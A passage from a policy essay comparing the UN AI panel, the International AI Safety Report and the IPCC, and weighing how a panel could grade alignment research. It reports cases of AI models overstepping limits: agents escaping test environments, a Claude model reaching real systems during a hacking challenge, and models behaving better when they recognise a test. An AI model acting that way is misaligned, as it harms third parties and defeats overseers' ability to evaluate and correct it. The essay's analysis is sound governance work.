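Another critic, Salvaggio (2026), objects to the panel's language in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, comparing its definition of AI with earlier ones. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed" to have some autonomy. The OECD removed both expressions in 2023, and the EU restored the reference to design in its 2024 AI Act. The UN panel describes AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither designers nor objectives. Salvaggio fears that governments will copy this wording and overlook the people who build the systems.

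The risk seems modest. The panel introduced its description with "broadly speaking" and did not present it as legal text. Salvaggio himself quotes another passage of the report that identifies design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. A law can also define the technology in one article and put duties on developers in others, as the AI Act does.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, make a stronger version of the argument about the September brief. They accuse the panel of treating a company's failures of security and oversight as a fault in the model. In their view, the agents did exactly what OpenAI had built them to do, given a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it, and few enforced rules. They also object to passages that seem to give the agents human motives, and want more emphasis on legal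 liability.

The panel had anticipated some of this. It explains in the brief that words such as "cheat" and "try" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which follows from "deliberate corporate choices" about training, testing and deployment. It also discusses liability, though it says this raises hard questions about causation and reasonable care.

Much of the disagreement is about what "misalignment" means. Suppose a company wants its agents to stay inside a test environment, but its training rewards agents that get out. Their escape is predictable, but it is still not what the company wanted. Researchers can call that misalignment without excusing the company, just as engineers can say that a car's brakes failed without excusing the manufacturer. The critics still have a point about emphasis, because an official who reads mainly about misalignment rather than negligence may think first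 of funding research instead of enforcing the law.

### The Singapore Consensus

Experts agree more easily on what AI safety research to do than on how dangerous AI is. In April 2025, Singapore hosted a conference that produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. The participants divided the research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of a second conference in Singapore in May 2026 and takes account of more capable AI agents and growing misuse.

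Someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely can still sign a list of research priorities, because better tests would also help prevent fraud or ordinary errors. The consensus is therefore weak evidence about the size of any particular risk. Researchers who set priorities for their own field may also benefit if governments fund those priorities. Singapore said it organised the second conference to drive investment in safety research.

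### Comparison with the IPCC

| Body | Who writes | Governments' role | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | A team that the chair selects | Nominate advisers, who comment but do not approve | About a year between editions |
| UN panel | 40 members, with help from UN staff | Appoint the members but do not approve the text | Annual reports, with briefs in between |
| Singapore Consensus | Conference participants | Singapore organises the conference | Updated after about a year |
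| IPCC | Hundreds of volunteer authors | Set the outline, nominate authors and approve the summary line by line | About five to seven years per assessment |

The AI bodies are more independent of governments than the IPCC, because no delegation can delete a finding from their reports. This independence also explains much of their speed. The UN panel produced its preliminary report in about four months, while IPCC governments are still arguing about publication dates. But governments have less reason to stand by the AI reports, because they have not accepted them line by line.

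It is hard to make an AI assessment panel independent of companies. Climate scientists can measure temperatures or ice without an oil company's permission, but AI researchers often need a developer's cooperation to examine its newest systems. Even a panel with no company employees would depend partly on what developers chose to disclose.

The AI assessments share people and sources, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Bengio leads the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, and he helped write the 2025 Singapore Consensus. Two of the UN panel's members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the 2026 safety report. Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee to the safety report's advisory panel in 2025. Both bodies warn of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must act on thin evidence or risk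 acting too late, and the UN panel cites the safety report for it.

Governments can't edit the UN panel's findings, but they could still change its mandate or close it. The General Assembly may decide during a review in 2027 whether the panel's terms of reference should continue.

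## What a consensus assessment of alignment research would require

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. A panel could have a narrower scope than the existing AI reports and assess only which alignment methods work, how well they work, and how certain the evidence is. It would need agreed terms and outcomes, repeated independent studies, access to the evidence and a way to grade it, enough qualified people without a stake in the findings, and a pace that matches the field.

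### Agreed terms and outcomes

Alignment researchers can count how often a model misbehaves in a test, but developers mainly want to know what it will do outside one. A panel on heart drugs has more direct evidence because it can count strokes, which are among the outcomes that matter to patients.

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking challenge with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the challenge and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The reason could be better training or the models' awareness that they were being tested. A panel could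 therefore agree on how often each model misbehaved and still be unable to say whether the training had worked.

Some shared vocabulary is emerging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests its case on eight main claims, such as that severe misalignment of an unknown and pervasive kind is "very unlikely". It separately addresses misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. UK AISI's research agenda, *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, aims to turn the field's abstract problems into measurable tasks. But Ajeya Cotra of the evaluator METR thinks companies' safety claims are still too imprecise to verify or disprove. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she adds that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control.

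For now, a panel could probably agree on measures of specific behaviours, such as how often a model lies in a given set of situations, but it could not agree on a measure of whether a model is "aligned".

### Repeated independent studies

At least one important finding has held up in several laboratories. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write code with hidden security flaws, and it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with other kinds of bad training data. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, lists their paper.

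Companies have also begun to test across company lines. The survey lists a pilot exercise between Anthropic and OpenAI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, one team studied the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Most alignment results are hard to repeat. Outsiders can retrain an open model, which anyone can download, but not a company's newest one. Two teams that use the same model and tests may also make the same mistake, just as climate projections can rely on the same faulty model. Companies have little reason to publish failed methods, so a panel would probably face publication bias, as reviewers of antidepressants did.

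### Whether experts agree about quality

Any grading scheme depends on judgment, so panel members must be able to recognise good research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested something close to this. They had an AI model write 135 proposals for safety research and asked ten researchers with six months to four years of experience to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

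| Judgments compared | Agreement with other researchers |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| After discussion, strong confidence only | 68% |
| Final test, second opinion assembled from separate scores | 77% |
| Final test, second opinion from one person who scored both proposals | 83% |

Chance alone would produce about 50% agreement. Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which rose clearly above chance only when a researcher had discussed the proposals and was strongly confident. Those cases made up 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion.

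The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, and Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would score 77% on it. Nobody sat the test to produce that figure. Baig and colleagues calculated it as follows:

1. They kept pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Her preference became the correct answer.
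2. For each proposal, they randomly picked a score from one of the two researchers who had not discussed it with her.
3. They treated the proposal with the higher score as the choice of a second judge, and left out ties.
4. They counted how often this choice matched hers, which was 77% of the time across 85 pairs.

The second "judge" may therefore be two people, one for each proposal. Baig and colleagues think this slightly understates agreement, because some people score more generously than others. The 83% figure avoids this problem but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. Both figures probably overstate how much a panel would agree, though, because the selection removed the close calls, and a panel can't limit itself to questions on which someone already feels sure.

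The reasons for disagreement are more encouraging. In the recorded discussions, 32% of disagreements arose because someone misread a proposal, found it confusing or didn't know about earlier work. A good systematic review would prevent many of these. Another 21% were about how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality, which matters less to a panel that asks only what works. The 23% that came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would carry over to new situations, are the hardest to remove, because discussion can reveal those differences but only further experiments can settle them.

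TASTE is also indirect evidence, in GRADE's sense, because its researchers judged plans, while a panel would judge finished studies. Experts outside alignment disagree about plans too. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 research proposals, and their scores correlated at 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three expert judges compared proposals from published papers with proposals by an AI model and were unanimous on only 5–12% of pairs. Medical raters agreed poorly when they relied on impressions and much better once they used GRADE, so a common method might also help alignment researchers agree.

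### Three claims, graded

Alignment research has no grading scheme of its own, but a panel could borrow from the IPCC and GRADE. The ratings below are illustrative. No panel has made them, and another reader could reasonably choose different ones.

| Claim | IPCC evidence and agreement | IPCC confidence | GRADE: reasons to rate down | GRADE certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave in unrelated situations | Robust, high | High | None | High |
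| AI agents can find training methods that make companies' main models misbehave less | Limited, medium | Low | Indirectness (two levels) | Low |
| Methods that work on today's models will also work on far more capable ones | Limited, low | None given | Indirectness (two levels), risk of bias (one level) | Very low |

The claim about bad examples describes emergent misalignment. Researchers can test it by training copies of one model on different data and comparing them. This resembles a randomised trial, so the evidence starts at high certainty, and it stays there because the claim is only that the effect can happen. A claim about how often it happens in ordinary commercial training should be rated lower, because the experimenters chose their data to produce the effect.

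The claim about AI agents comes from one company, Anthropic, which reported in August 2026 that its AI agents, working as alignment researchers, had reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception, in small open models. The company acknowledged that its tests were only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that it had not checked whether the gains would last through extensive further training. A panel assessing large commercial models would therefore rate the evidence down twice for indirectness. If the panel asked only whether the agents had improved those small models on those tests, it would have no reason to rate the evidence down for indirectness.

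GRADE has no separate penalty for a result that only one team has produced. A panel could treat the missing replications as possible publication bias, but it would be guessing. The IPCC's scale deals with this more directly, because a single team's work counts as limited evidence however good it is. The "medium" agreement rating is also a guess here, since few outsiders have tested the claim. Other teams can test it, because Anthropic has released the software it used.

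Officials probably care most about the claim about future systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says he thinks most current models are fairly well aligned but remains very worried about later ones. If he is right, success with today's models is weak evidence about their successors. The panel would rate the evidence down two levels for that reason, and one more for risk of bias, because models may behave better when they recognise a test.

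The panel would have to say prominently that "very low certainty" does not mean the methods will fail.

### People without a stake

Many of the people who know the newest models best work for the companies that make them, or did so recently. Joe Benton, one of the TASTE researchers, left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026. He announced in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that he would join METR, which reviews Anthropic's risk reports. Such moves give an evaluator people who know where to look, but those people may be judging former colleagues.

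Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, depends on Anthropic's permission and is too close to it socially. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. METR also works from Constellation, a research centre in California that hosts some of those employees. Baig and colleagues recruited their ten researchers from Constellation and one fellowship programme, so their study of independent judgment drew on much the same community.

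METR's conduct is mixed evidence on Gyges's objection. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the company's evidence alone. An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would not have published that. But METR used other evidence to reach the same conclusion as Anthropic, and in two reviews that autumn it again agreed that risks were low. Outsiders can't easily tell whether METR agreed because it is close to Anthropic or because the facts supported the conclusions.

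A panel could recruit statisticians, computer security specialists and psychologists who design tests. They could check much of the reasoning without having built any of the models. Insiders could testify without voting, as specialists did at the NIH's conferences. Any alignment researchers on the panel might still have intellectual conflicts of interest, even if no company paid them.

### Access to the evidence

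METR's reviews of Anthropic show that being able to see evidence is different from being able to publish it. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither.

Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples missing from the public version, so a panel that read only public documents would not have reached this conclusion.

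METR saw much more evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR published a list of what it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it especially important for readers to see that evidence themselves.

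Outside access to AI companies' internal systems is improving. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same use of its internal tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company computers and desks. According to Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, Anthropic cannot stop them from publishing a risk analysis, though it can require some redactions. But a consensus panel would need similar terms from several rival companies, and each would want to keep its secrets from panel members with ties to the others.

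Outside requests can also reveal what a company has overlooked. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff gathering transcripts for METR found a fourth case in a set the search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

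### Pace

METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. Over a year, it grows by a factor of

2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

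Public models can now do tasks of about 27 hours. If the trend continued, a panel that started now and took a year would publish when models could do 270-hour tasks, which is nearly seven working weeks.

The exact factor is uncertain. METR's earlier estimate of a doubling every seven months would mean growth of only about 3.3 times a year. In January, METR (2026) cautioned that the trend depended somewhat on the mix of tasks, and that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. But even the slower rate is far too fast for a panel that reports every five years.

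METR's own reviews have this problem. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review was published on 5 November, nearly four months after that date, which was enough time for one more doubling.

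Some findings stay valid longer than others. Emergent misalignment is a fact about how models learn, and it has already held across several changes of model, but a figure for how well a method prevents deception may not hold for the next model. A panel could publish each rating with the models tested and a deadline for rechecking it, as living guidelines do for new drugs. It could not safely leave the judging to AI, because the best model on the TASTE test matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time.

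### A field where quick assessment worked

Cryptographers recently judged a difficult AI result in two weeks. An internal Claude model had found a new quantum attack on some systems that use lattice cryptography, which hides secrets in high-dimensional grids and is meant to resist future quantum computers. Anthropic gave its findings to several cryptographers on 16 November 2026, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) published its assessment on 30 November. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes CIRG as a new panel of 21 experts.

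In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the panel explained that the attack gained an advantage as one part of a system grew very large. Against the smallest versions of the current US standards, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, which is beyond any computer. The panel therefore advised people to keep moving to the new standards.

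Cryptography met nearly all the conditions that alignment research struggles to meet. The attack had an exact definition and a formula for its running time. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, a computer checked every step of the proofs using the language Lean. The panel did not need ten laboratories to repeat the work, nor did it need to trust Anthropic's account of it. At METR's rate, AI time horizons would have grown only about 9% while the panel deliberated.

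A proof checker can't determine whether a result matters in practice, so the panel had to estimate the cost of attacking real systems, and used AI models to help. It expected others to improve the attack soon but gave no probability, and it left open whether improvements would threaten the standards. In these forecasts, the cryptographers relied on judgment, much as alignment researchers do. The panel also asked AI companies to report which systems they had failed to break and how hard they had tried, because failed attacks are useful evidence.

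Even cryptographers don't always have access to the details they need to check a claim. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in other cryptography that protects the internet, and had reported them to the US government. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but did not publish the details, so outside experts can't yet check that claim as they checked the lattice results.

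### Whether to assess alignment now

The case for starting an assessment now is that companies and governments are already making decisions that its findings would inform. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some training to improve safety, and that some researchers and industry leaders want AI development overall to slow down. Without a joint assessment, officials must rely on each company's description of its own methods. A panel would help them even if it found mostly weak evidence, because it could name the experiments that would settle the main disputes.

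Officials could read more certainty into the assessment than the panel intended. The phrase "experts assess alignment methods" sounds reassuring, and a company could quote one favourable rating from a page of poor ones.

Assessing only narrow empirical claims reduces that danger. A panel could already state the claim about bad training examples firmly, and two readers with opposite views about the future of AI could both sign it. But readers may overlook what the ratings leave out, as with the IPCC's 2007 sea-level range. A panel that rated ten tests on current models and left out future models could mislead readers without making a false statement. To avoid this, it would need to print the untested claim about future models beside the tested ones, with its low rating.

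Others would wait, because early consensus could entrench one approach. Suppose a panel finds that monitoring has more evidence behind it than some newer method. Funders then pay for more monitoring studies, the next panel finds the gap has widened, and the newer method still has "limited evidence" because nobody has paid to test it. This would be especially harmful if the popular method works on present models but not on later ones, which is close to what Hubinger fears. Cotra's view that the field should produce much more evidence before anyone tries to verify safety claims gives this side some support, though she does not argue against consensus panels.

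The entrenchment argument is a strong objection to ranking research programmes but a weaker one to grading particular results. Companies and funders already favour some approaches, usually without publishing their reasons or the objections. A panel that graded individual claims, published minority views and made no funding recommendations would entrench those approaches less than a list of research priorities would. It could start with a dozen claims about models that outsiders can download and test without a company's permission.
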